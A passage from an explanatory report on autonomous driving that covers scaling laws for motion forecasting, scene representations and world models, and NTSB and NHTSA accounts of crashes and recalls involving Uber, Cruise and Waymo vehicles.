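A company with a large fleet can also train on more recorded human driving. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues measured how much this helps, using 447,000 hours of driving by the safety drivers in Waymo's cars. As with self-play, the models received a ready-made description of the scene, which gave the outlines, positions and speeds of road users over the past five seconds, the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights.

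The models predict the next 11 seconds for eight road users together, one of which may be the Waymo car. They work like language models, but choose small movements where a language model chooses words. If $S$ is the scene and $a_t^m$ the movement of road user $m$ at step $t$, the probability of a whole future is

$$p(A_1, \ldots, A_T \mid S) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \prod_{m=1}^{8} p\big(a_t^m \mid A_{<t}, S\big),$$

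where $A_{<t}$ stands for all eight road users' movements up to that step. Within one step the eight move independently. In the next step, each can respond to what the others just did. If the oncoming driver slows down in one predicted future, the turning car can go in that future. Prediction and planning are therefore parts of a single calculation, which avoids the fixed order that froze Trautman's robot.

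Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, using seven different amounts of computation. They measured each model's loss, which is lower when the model gave more probability to what road users actually did. As computation increased, the best loss fell along a power law, so each tenfold increase reduced it by about the same proportion. Language models follow the same pattern. Using ten times as much computation well requires a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as much data.

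The best driving models were about 50 times smaller than the best language models trained with the same amount of computation. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving needs less stored knowledge and more spatial reasoning, and that most recorded driving is uninteresting, so a model needs many examples to learn less common behaviour. Gigaflow's small network fits this pattern. Small models also suit cars, which have to make decisions quickly on limited hardware. But the models in the study received only boxes, lines and lights as input, which could not show an officer's hand signal.

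More computing also improved the driving itself. The researchers adapted each model to plan for the Waymo car along a given route and ran it in a closed-loop simulator for 30 seconds at a time, among recorded and simulated road users. They counted a run as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled much further or much less far than the human driver had. Failures fell steadily as the computing used in training rose. Because the measure combines collisions with progress relative to the human driver, it does not show how quickly collisions alone declined. The result still contradicts the idea that learning from recordings has stopped bringing improvements, at least up to this scale.

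The models predicted the Waymo car's own movements better than those of other vehicles, even though the intentions of the person driving it were just as hidden from them, and the advantage grew with more computing. Baniodeh and colleagues attribute the difference to perception, because the car has a complete, noise-free record of its own motion but has to estimate other vehicles' positions and speeds from its sensors. Waymo's safety drivers may also drive more predictably than the public. If perception does explain the difference, some of the apparent difficulty of predicting people comes from the difficulty of observing them.

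Recordings of other drivers were still useful. A model trained only on other road users could predict the Waymo car fairly well, and every ten miles of observed driving were as useful for training as two to three miles of the car's own. All of these observations came from Waymo's sensors, so observed miles from other sources may be less useful.

At the highest levels of computing the loss began to flatten. A power law plus a constant,

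$$L(C) = a\,C^{b} + L_\infty,$$

fitted the results much better than a power law alone, where $C$ is the amount of computing, $b$ is negative, and $L_\infty$ is a floor that no amount of computing would remove. One explanation is that the floor is the real unpredictability of road users. If so, the models are approaching the limit of what anyone could forecast from such a scene, and a car has to allow for the remaining uncertainty in its plans. But the floor may come from the study itself. The dataset was limited and its examples overlapped, because the researchers took a new one every 1.5 seconds from the same 30-second recordings. They also suspect the description of the scene, which contained only a basic set of features from the perception system. Training the same models on richer input, such as features taken directly from the camera images, would show whether the floor drops.

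## How the car represents the world: object lists, learned features and world models

Waymo's scaling study left open whether its models would improve with a richer description of the scene. That depends on what the simpler description leaves out and whether the missing information affects the driving.

### One scene, four descriptions

Suppose a self-driving car is in the right-hand lane of a street with two lanes in its direction. Thirty metres ahead, a row of traffic cones closes the lane for roadworks. The row cuts across the lane and then runs along the lane line, with one cone every ten metres. A worker just beyond the first cone holds up a palm to stop traffic. Between the car and the cones, a cyclist glances over one shoulder before moving left.

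| Description | Worker | Cyclist | Cones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object list | Pedestrian, 35 m ahead, 0 km/h | Cyclist, 15 m ahead, 14 km/h | Several separate objects |
| Bird's-eye grid | One or two filled cells | A few filled cells | A dotted line of filled cells |
| Learned features | Numbers that may or may not preserve the gesture | Numbers that may or may not preserve the glance | Numbers that may or may not link the cones |
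| Language | "A worker is telling you to stop" | "A cyclist is about to move left" | "The right lane is closed" |

Pal's CARLA system uses an object list. For each road user within 60 metres, it records position, velocity, heading, outline and type (vehicle or pedestrian). The worker would be listed as a stationary pedestrian, with no field for the raised palm, so the list would not show that the car had to wait. The car might also start to overtake just as the cyclist pulls out. Even if the list included the exact position of every cone, the positions alone would not show that the lane was closed, because a slow car can steer through a ten-metre gap. The planner must already treat a row of cones as marking a closed lane.

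A bird's-eye grid divides the ground into cells and marks what fills each one. A map 64 metres on a side, like the one in *Learning by cheating*, has 16,384 cells if each is half a metre wide. According to *PLAN-S* (2026), this view is popular because it preserves distances and layout. A grid can also mark a cell as occupied without identifying the object, so it could include the fences that were missing from PlanT 2.0's list. Labels in a few half-metre cells cannot show where a cyclist is looking, but many recent systems store learned numbers in each cell instead, which could capture some such details.

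Learned features are numbers that a network computes from the sensor data, and no programmer decides what they stand for. A typical network divides a camera image of 512 by 256 pixels into 512 small squares and turns each square into a vector of several hundred numbers or more. These vectors can preserve information about gestures if training favoured detecting them, but nobody can check this by reading the numbers. The image can also lose detail before the network processes it. If the camera's view is 60 degrees wide, a worker 35 metres away is about 22 pixels tall in such an image, and the worker's raised hand is about two pixels long. The arm would still be visible, but a sharper image would improve the representation by making the signal much easier to read.

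Language can directly express what the worker wants and what the cones mean. But it usually lacks the exact distances needed for steering, and generating it takes time. The language model in Pal's system planned 6.4 seconds ahead but took between 8.4 and 24 seconds to answer, so the time each plan covered had passed before the plan was ready.

Designers also combine these forms. *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes AgentWorld, which keeps one learned vector for each road user, covering its type, shape, motion and relation to others. The paper argues that features covering the whole image use capacity on background and appearance that hardly matter for planning. The cyclist's vector could then include the glance, but a fact about the road as a whole, such as a closed lane, would have to be stored elsewhere.

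### Experiments with explicit descriptions

Converting an image into labels can only remove information, but it can still make driving easier to learn because the labels leave out differences in light, weather and paint that a network would otherwise have to learn to ignore.

Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun (2019), in *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?*, trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V by copying the game's autopilot. One network received only the camera image. Another also received the correct answers to standard computer vision problems, including the distance and object type at each pixel. On 40 test routes in parts of the city where neither network had driven, the extra inputs roughly doubled the success rate. Distance and object type helped most, while pixel motion and surface colour helped less.

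The descriptions still gave a clear advantage when a small network estimated them from the camera image, even though they then added no information to the image. All the networks drove almost perfectly on routes they had trained on, so the descriptions helped by improving driving in new places. A network with the same structure, trained without labels, needed about ten times as much data to match the one that estimated the descriptions.

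The driving task was very simple, however. The networks only steered, while a separate controller held the car at 25 miles per hour, and every turn at a junction was a right turn. No network had to judge a gap in traffic or decide whether to yield. The experiment shows that explicit perception helps a car follow a road and avoid obstacles, but it did not test most of what people mean by decision-making.

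In *Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving* (2020), Behl, Chitta and colleagues studied how detailed the labels need to be. In CARLA, they replaced the camera image with the true label of every pixel. Six classes (road, lane marking, vehicle, pedestrian, green light and red light) worked at least as well as fourteen, which also included buildings, fences, poles, plants and signs. With fourteen classes, the car drove more timidly and ran out of time more often. But when the researchers relabelled lane markings as road, which left every label correct but less detailed, the success rate fell from 67 to 29 per cent.

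The same pattern appeared when a network estimated the labels. Finely drawn labels for fourteen classes took about 7,500 hours of human work and gave a success rate of 50 per cent, while roughly drawn labels for six classes took about 50 hours and gave 58 per cent. Labels also made results more consistent between training runs. Five runs of a network that drove directly from the image averaged 26 per cent, and the best run succeeded twice as often as the worst. Five runs with the rough labels averaged 58 per cent and varied much less.

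Which classes matter depends on the test, and in this one a drive failed only if the car hit something or ran out of time, so reading traffic signs did not count towards the result. A system with these six classes would treat the cones at the roadworks as background.

These results seem to conflict with *Learning by cheating*, where a network that drove from a map drawn from the camera image did worse than one that used the image directly. One difference is that Zhou and colleagues kept the image as an input alongside the labels, so the network had other evidence when a label was wrong. Behl and colleagues discarded the image, but their labels kept the camera's viewpoint, so the system did not have to work out where everything lay on the ground. The 2016 sample-complexity result supports training on labelled steps, but does not require the car to drive from the labels alone. On real recordings,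 a camera image helped even some planners that already had the true scene.

### What networks represent without labels

A network may develop something like an object list or a forecast by itself. Researchers look for this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to extract a fact, such as where the car in the next lane will be in two seconds, from the network's internal numbers. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) probes three networks that receive positions and maps instead of images. One learned to drive by imitation, another learned by reinforcement learning, and the third is SMART, a traffic-forecasting model.

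With more training data, the driving networks became better at disregarding distant vehicles, but they still did not single out the dangerous ones in time. The signal for a vehicle the car was about to hit became strong only in the last second before the collision, too late to avoid it. This was clearest in the network trained by imitation, because the one trained by reinforcement learning rarely crashed. Both networks drove worse and left the road more often when all other vehicles were removed, although this should make driving easier. They had apparently learned to use the surrounding traffic as a cue for where to go.

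Jeon and colleagues then changed the network's internal numbers for one nearby vehicle, in effect changing its forecast of that vehicle's position. The car's plan changed in 113 of 181 cases. In one example, the car was going straight, but the plan read from the network curved away from that path, and the network's forecast for a vehicle alongside was also wrong. Correcting the forecast moved the plan back towards a straight path. This suggests that poor forecasts do harm these networks' plans. Distelzweig and colleagues found little benefit from true futures, but their planners received them from outside, in a form they had not trained on, whereas Jeon and colleagues altered the forecast inside the network.

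The evidence is limited because the intervention corrected a real mistake in only 34 of the 181 cases. In the others, the researchers invented a conflict to see whether the plan would avoid it. They also read the new plan from the network with a second probe instead of letting the car drive it. Still, the intervention is stronger evidence than the readout because, as *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) notes, finding information with a probe does not establish that the network uses it.

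Much less is known about networks that drive from cameras. *ForeDrive* (2026) trained a small decoder to turn the internal features of such a network back into pictures of the scene, at present and up to four seconds later. The pictures suggest that the features retain the general layout, but they are far too coarse to show whether the features also record a raised palm.

### Two meanings of "world model"

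A world model is a network that forecasts the whole scene, not only individual road users. Some world models generate realistic camera or lidar data for training and testing a car, and others predict in an abstract form that the car can use to plan. *Latent-WAM* (2026) makes a similar distinction between world models used as simulators and those used directly for planning.

The Waymo World Model, which Waymo announced on 6 February 2026 (Bloomberg, *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout*, 2026), generates simulated driving scenes. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments and was trained on a very large and varied set of videos. According to Waymo (2026), further training enabled the model to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control the output through the car's driving actions, the layout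 of roads and road users, or a text prompt that changes the weather or creates a whole scene. The published examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac and a lorry facing the wrong way.

Control over the car's actions makes it possible to test what would have happened if the car had gone ahead instead of yielding, which a plain recording can't show. Methods that rebuild a recorded scene in 3D can show this only near the original route. Farther away, the picture breaks down because the cameras never captured what the car would have seen from there. A generator fills in the missing parts.

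Wayve has built generators of this kind since GAIA-1 in 2023. *GAIA-2* (2025) describes a version that produces matching video for several cameras and lets engineers set the car's motion, the other road users, the weather and the road layout. Wayve launched GAIA-3 in December 2025 with 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2, according to MarkLines' *Wayve, UK, launches GAIA-3, to evaluate and validate autonomous driving AI safely*.

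With a world model of the second kind, the car at the left turn would encode the current scene as a set of numbers, predict how those numbers would change if it went now and if it waited, and choose the action with the better predicted outcome. It would not need to produce a picture. Some systems combine the two ideas. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) includes Think2Drive, a simulator that works in a compact abstract space.

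### LeCun's argument against predicting pixels

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now at AMI Labs, is the best-known advocate of abstract prediction. In *World Models*, a set of lecture slides from April, LeCun (2026) says world models should predict the outcome of an action "in abstract representation space" and should not be world simulators or video generators.

His argument starts from the fact that much of what a camera records is unpredictable. Suppose a pixel on a windblown leaf will be either black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. A network that minimises the squared error will predict 0.5, a grey that never occurs, and the same thing happening across a whole image produces blur. Newer generators avoid the blur by drawing one possible future at random, but they still have to produce every leaf, and a choice between going and waiting needs none of them. Meta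 AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes the alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Let $x$ be a piece of video and $y$ the piece that follows. An encoder $E$ turns both into abstract descriptions, and a predictor $P$ learns to reduce

$$\big\| P\big(E(x), z\big) - E(y) \big\|,$$

where $z$ stands for whatever $x$ does not determine, such as whether the oncoming driver will brake. Trying different values of $z$ gives different possible futures. Because the error is measured between descriptions instead of images, the encoder can reduce it by leaving out what it cannot predict.

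Without a safeguard, the encoder would learn to give every video the same description, which would make the predictions perfect but useless. Researchers call this collapse, and training has to prevent it, for example by also requiring the descriptions to contain as much information as possible.

For driving, the weak point of the argument is that unpredictable things can be important. A leaf and a child at the kerb are both hard to predict, and the formula doesn't distinguish them. The requirement to preserve information discourages the model from dropping the child, and $z$ can represent the child's choices, but neither is specific to driving. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) therefore recommends judging such models by whether their predicted futures preserve the information needed for planning, as well as by prediction error.

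LeCun also has commercial interests on both sides. AMI Labs plans to sell systems based on abstract prediction, and when Wayve (2023) published GAIA-1, it named him as an investor and quoted him on the model.

### The test in Drive-JEPA

*Drive-JEPA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to driving. The researchers, several of them at the Chinese carmaker XPENG, started from V-JEPA 2, an encoder that Meta had trained on about a million hours of general video. V-JEPA hides parts of a video and learns to predict an abstract description of the hidden parts. To prevent collapse, it takes the target descriptions from a second encoder, which is a slowly updated average of the first and is not trained directly. Wang and colleagues continued this training on 330 hours of driving video.

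They then added a simple planner and trained the whole system to copy human drivers' paths. It used one front camera and no labels for cars, lanes or anything else. The scores below, out of 100, are from NAVSIM, the test on recorded real scenes.

| System | What its encoder learned to predict | Driving video in training | Encoder parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAW | Abstract features | About 20 hours | 21 million | 83.8 |
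| World4Drive | Abstract features | About 20 hours | 21 million | 85.1 |
| Epona | Video images | 128 hours | 1.1 billion | 86.2 |
| V-JEPA 2, unadapted | Abstract features | None | 307 million | 86.1 |
| Drive-JEPA | Abstract features | 330 hours | 307 million | 89.0 |

Drive-JEPA scored almost three points more than Epona with an encoder less than a third of the size. It also beat several systems trained with labels, including Transfuser, an older design that uses cameras and lidar and scored 84.0. This supports LeCun's view that a network can learn useful features for driving without reproducing images.

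But the comparison changes several things at once. Drive-JEPA had more than twice as much driving video as Epona, as well as the million hours of general video used to train V-JEPA 2. Without the extra driving video, V-JEPA 2 only equalled Epona. The two smaller abstract predictors, which had little video, did worse than the image generator. The amount of video may therefore matter more than whether a network predicts pixels or features. Wang and colleagues reply that abstract prediction is what made it practical to train on so much video. Their training took about three days on eight graphics processors.

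Better features also mattered less once the planner improved. Wang and colleagues built a fuller system that generates 32 candidate paths and chooses one, and tested it on a newer version of NAVSIM. Replacing a standard image encoder with V-JEPA 2 raised the score by 1.7 points to 85.8, and the 330 hours of driving video added only another 0.3. Training the planner on several good paths per scene, instead of the single human one, made its candidates more varied but lowered the score to 84.5, because the car switched between paths from one moment to the next. Adding a preference for paths close to the previous choice raised the score by 3.3 points to 87.8, mainly by making the ride smoother.

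Drive-JEPA tests only part of LeCun's proposal, since the system uses prediction to train the encoder and does not predict the results of its actions while driving. In closed-loop driving on Bench2Drive it scored 64.5, well below the 95.2 of TFv6, though Wang and colleagues present that test as evidence for their planner and not for the video training. *LaLa-World* (2026) compares the two ways of predicting more closely, giving an abstract predictor and an image generator the same image encoder and the same kinds of training data. The abstract predictor planned better and faster, and needed less training. The actions were phrases in ordinary language, however, so the result may not apply to steering a car.

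### The case for generating images

LeCun's objection does not apply to a simulator that tests the whole car, because the simulator must supply the camera images and lidar data that the car drives from. An abstract prediction cannot show whether the perception software would detect an elephant at dusk. Even details that planning should ignore, such as glare or moving shadows, are useful in the simulator, because engineers need to know whether those details confuse the car.

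A generator can also use knowledge from outside driving. Most simulation models in the industry learn only from a company's own recordings. Waymo says its advantage is that Genie 3 had already learned from general video about events its fleet has never encountered. If the long tail is the main difficulty, this is the strongest argument for generators, because it offers practice on situations that would take far too long to record.

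There is less evidence that the simulations are accurate. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve says that tests in GAIA-3 closely match real driving results and that the share of synthetic tests it had to reject fell fivefold. Waymo's announcement includes demonstrations but no such comparison. Engineers can check a generated highway against recordings but not a generated tornado, so accuracy is hardest to confirm for the events where a generator is most useful.

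It is also uncertain whether a car drives better if its own planner learns by generating images. Epona's score shows that such training can produce good features, better than those of two of the abstract predictors. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) says it is unclear whether realistic video generators represent physical laws reliably enough to help planning.

### How Waymo combines them

Waymo's production system uses several kinds of representation at once. Its Foundation Model, which Waymo also calls a world model, has two parts that process the sensor data. The fast part combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and produces a list of objects and their properties, along with learned features. The slow part is a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini and then adapted to driving. Both feed a third part, which predicts what other road users will do, draws a detailed map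 and proposes paths for the car.

At the roadworks, the object list would give the worker's exact position, so a separate safety check could confirm that a proposed path leaves enough room. The learned features could show that the worker's arm is raised, and the language-and-vision model could recognise that the lane is closed. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle. The lanes around it may be empty, so a planner given only the positions of objects could drive past, while the language-and-vision model can signal that the car should take another route or turn round.

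Outside the car, the explicit list also reduces the computation needed for large-scale simulation, because the simulator can move objects around without producing images, and it gives a clear basis for scoring how well the car drove. Training still adjusts the whole network together, and learned features carry information between the parts, so the planner does not depend on the list alone. This partly answers Elluswamy's complaint that a hand-built interface loses information, while keeping the list available for checking.

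EMMA, a research model that Waymo published in 2024, relies much more heavily on language. Hwang, Xu and colleagues describe in *EMMA* how they built it on Gemini. The model works directly from camera images, but its other inputs, including route instructions and the car's own speed, are text, and so are its outputs. It writes both planned paths and the positions of detected cars as numerical coordinates. Using text for all these tasks lets one network plan, detect objects and describe the road layout, depending on the prompt.

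Training EMMA on these three tasks together gave better results on all three than training a separate model for each. Like the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, this suggests that learning to describe a scene explicitly helps a network to plan. Hwang and colleagues also list serious limits. EMMA can process only a few images at a time, uses neither lidar nor radar, and needs a lot of computing power. Its short memory would make it hard to keep track of a cyclist who glanced back several seconds ago and then disappeared behind a van.

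### Does reasoning in language help in rare situations?

Language models are trained on text and pictures from far beyond driving, so they may be able to interpret a raised palm or a burning car without having encountered one on the road. Liu and Feng suggested using them as one remedy for the curse of rarity. EMMA yielded to a dog on the road although it had not been trained to detect dogs, which gives the idea some support. But that was a single scene, and a network can avoid an object in its path without any reasoning in words.

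Waymo reports that EMMA's planning improved by 6.7 per cent overall when the model wrote out its reasoning before giving a path. There is no separate result for rare scenes, and most driving is routine, so the reasoning may have helped mostly in ordinary traffic. The written explanation may also differ from what determined the path, and Waymo lists checking these intermediate steps among EMMA's unsolved problems.

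A better test would drive the same car through many rare scenes with and without the language model, and count how often the model made the outcome better or worse. Pal's audit comes closer to the situations that matter because it covers closed-loop driving and a model designed for rare cases, but it has no comparison run without the model. It does show how little influence such a model can have in practice. Pal's planner gives the model a short list of paths that have already passed a safety check, and the model picks one. In 36 test drives, the car stayed in its lane, the default option, for 91 per cent of the control steps.

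## Accidents and recalls: what the car saw and what it did

When a self-driving car fails on a public road, its logs show what the sensors recorded, how the software interpreted it and what the car then did. Outsiders seldom get the logs, but in the United States they can read two kinds of official document that draw on them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected accidents in depth and publishes its findings, but it cannot order changes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, can open investigations and force recalls. A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must file a report with NHTSA describing the defect, how it was discovered and the remedy. For a driverless fleet, the remedy is usually a software update, which the cars often receive before the company files the report.

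These documents often contain enough to answer four questions about a failure, which follow the steps of the left turn. Did the sensors register the object? Did the software describe it correctly? Did the software forecast its motion correctly? Was the action right, given what the software had worked out by then? Without the condition in the last question, we would blame planning for almost every failure in the official files, because almost all of them ended with the car doing the wrong thing.

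### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. A test driver was behind the wheel. The NTSB's 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, uses the logs to reconstruct how the software classified her and predicted her movements.

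| Seconds before impact | Label | Expected movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No forecast yet |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Stays still, or travels along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travels along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moves into the car's path |

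Radar detected her in the dark when the car was about 110 metres away. A car travelling at 44 mph that brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 28 metres, so braking at any time in the next four seconds or so would have saved her.

The software's forecast depended on how it labelled an object. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane, and it treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. Each time her label changed, the software also discarded her earlier positions, so the forecast could not take into account that she was moving steadily across the road. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and the NTSB found that its design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

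When the software computed that a collision was coming, 1.2 seconds ahead, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent hard braking at false alarms, and relied on the test driver to step in. The driver had been looking at a phone. By the end of that second, braking could no longer prevent the collision, and in such cases the software was designed only to give an alert and slow the car gradually. The car hit her at 39 mph. By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, full braking from the start of that second would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph.

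The description, the forecast and the action were all wrong, and the errors were connected. The forecast failed because the software discarded the object's history each time it changed the label. A better classifier might have saved Herzberg, but so might software that kept her history without ever settling what she was. The case closely resembles Wayve's example of a person walking a bicycle.

Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through newer software and told the NTSB that the new version identified a pedestrian at about 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber had an interest in that result, but the sensor data were identical, so the difference came from the software.

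The NTSB named the test driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's weak safety procedures among the contributing factors.

### Two collisions in San Francisco, 2023

On 23 March 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company, ran into the back of an articulated city bus at about 10 mph. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive at the time, said the car had detected both of the bus's joined sections as it pulled out ahead, and had recognised them as one vehicle. The rear section then hid the front one. The software kept predicting the bus's movement from where it expected the front section to go, and gave this more weight than the movement of the rear section, which was visible and slowing down, so the car braked too late.

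Cruise recalled the software in 300 cars. The crash was about as pure a prediction failure as any in the records. The error came from the software's use of more detailed information about the bus, and software that treated the back of the bus as a plain box would probably have stopped in time.

The second collision ended Cruise's driverless service. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the kerb with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise filed a recall report for 950 vehicles the next month. In it, the company attributed the dragging to its collision-detection software, which could make a car pull out of traffic after a crash when it should have stayed where it was. In this case the software had classed the impact as a collision from the side.

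Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise's lawyers hired, examined the logs and published its analysis in January 2024. A wide-angle camera had the woman's legs in view from the impact until the final stop. The software detected them briefly but neither classified nor tracked them. It classified the collision as a knock on the side of the car, which was badly wrong, though pulling over would have been a reasonable response to one. A human driver would also have remembered that the woman was in front of the bonnet a moment earlier and inferred that she was probably under the car.

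### A towed pickup, a pole and a chain

On 11 December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The pickup was at an angle, partly in the centre turn lane and partly in a traffic lane. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Waymo filed a recall for 444 vehicles in February 2024. According to the company, the software predicted the pickup's movement wrongly because of the persistent mismatch between the direction the pickup faced and the direction it moved.

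The cars had detected the pickup and had presumably measured its position well enough. A vehicle's heading usually predicts where it will go next, but not when something else is pulling it. Linking the two trucks in the software's description of the scene would have made the forecast easy, so whether that description was correct depends on whether it needed to include the link. Two cars running the same software made the same mistake within minutes, whereas a second human driver would not necessarily have repeated the first one's error.

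In May 2024 a Waymo pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole, a fixed object whose motion should be trivial to predict. The software had detected and located the pole but, according to Waymo's recall report, had wrongly given it a low damage score, a number for how much harm hitting an object would do. WardsAuto reports that NHTSA opened an investigation that month, after 22 reports that included collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles, and that Waymo updated the software on 6 June.

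In May 2025, Waymo issued another recall, this time for 1,212 vehicles, which NHTSA listed under the heading *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier*. Waymo knew of 16 collisions between 2022 and 2024, none with injuries, according to KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes*. It is hard to tell from outside whether the cars failed to detect the barriers or misjudged them. The sensors may barely register a thin chain across a driveway, but the software could also have detected the chain and scored it as harmless, as it did the pole.

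### Cars that recognised the hazard and drove on

American drivers must stop for a school bus and stay stopped while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In September 2025, Waymo cars began setting off too early after stopping for such buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote, the software contains features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed the method for predicting what other road users intend. After that, the software sometimes computed that the waiting car was in the bus's way, and moved the car to clear the road.

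The sensors and the description of the scene were evidently fine, because the cars had been stopping or had already stopped for the buses. The forecast was wrong, and so was the choice of action, since a car should not pass a bus with its lights flashing even if it is in the way. The remedy changed this ranking of priorities. Waymo acknowledged that the features had been present before without this result, and the faulty ranking had done no visible harm until the forecasts changed. In effect, the company ran an unplanned version of the swap experiments. It changed its prediction method across a fleet and the driving got worse, though the release may have contained other changes as well.

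NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), and Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions connected with the fault. In a November letter, the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 occasions on which Waymo cars had passed its buses, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo considered its fix sufficient and declined to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

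On 12 January 2026, two months after the update, an empty Waymo met a school bus on a four-lane street in Austin in clear daylight. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), states that the car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then prompted a remote assistant, a person in Novi, Michigan, who can advise the software, to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

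The fault in January therefore differed from the autumn's. The sensors had registered the bus, and the software had enough evidence to stop but not enough to determine by itself what it was seeing. It asked a human, who answered incorrectly. Moving off was the correct action given that answer, so changing the software's priorities could not have prevented it.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal check on whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Investigators noted that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished the update on 17 November 2025 (The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*). Publicity may have prompted some of those reports, and the fleet was also growing. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (Wilson 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*).

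Floods produced a simpler version of the same failure. In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because on faster roads a car might slow down but not stop after "detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Perception may have contributed, since a car that could measure the water's depth would not have to guess, but a car that has detected water and doesn't know whether it can cross should stop. To keep cars away from floods in the interim, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, according to NHTSA's letter on the recall.

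### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's problems with freeway roadworks led to two recalls in 2026 and the loss of its freeway service. On 11 and 19 April, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing a lane, much as the slow car could in the earlier roadworks example. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo wrote that the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" had not recognised the construction zone.

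The two halves of that sentence lead to opposite answers to the four questions. If the software failed to recognise the zone, its description of the road was wrong and the planner was not at fault. If it recognised the zone but gave more weight to another hazard, the error was in the decision. The words "and/or" allow for both, perhaps in the same car. The report is clearer about Phoenix, where the cars "did not recognize" the signs.

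Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo updated the software on the 3,871 affected vehicles to recognise construction zones better, rank them higher among freeway hazards and slow the car when it might be inside one. It also added better information about planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help.

The failures then resumed, with eight more cases of cars in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. On 6 November Waymo updated the software again to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered coned-off freeway lanes. The Machine Record places the incursions near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

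The next day a Waymo tried to overtake police officers who were slowing all the traffic on a California freeway. In this manoeuvre, called a traffic break or rolling roadblock, one or more patrol cars weave slowly across every lane with their lights on, so that nobody passes and the road ahead empties. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan writes that he had never heard of a traffic break when he first encountered one in California, but he stayed behind the police car.

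A car that steers round a patrol car has detected it, and its software may have predicted the weaving well enough to find a gap. But the software either did not represent what the weaving meant or did not act on that meaning, which a forecast of the patrol car's path does not include.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars, then banned Waymo from all the state's freeways, calling the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept driving into zones where people were working. Waymo stopped freeway trips across the country soon after. On 19 November it filed the second recall, while still developing a remedy. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

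Press reports disagree about the size of this recall. Rivers, drawing on the recall documents, gives 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems, which is consistent with Wilkins's figure of over 4,400. Another report gives 3,871, but that is the figure for the earlier construction-zone recall.

### The officer who disappeared from view

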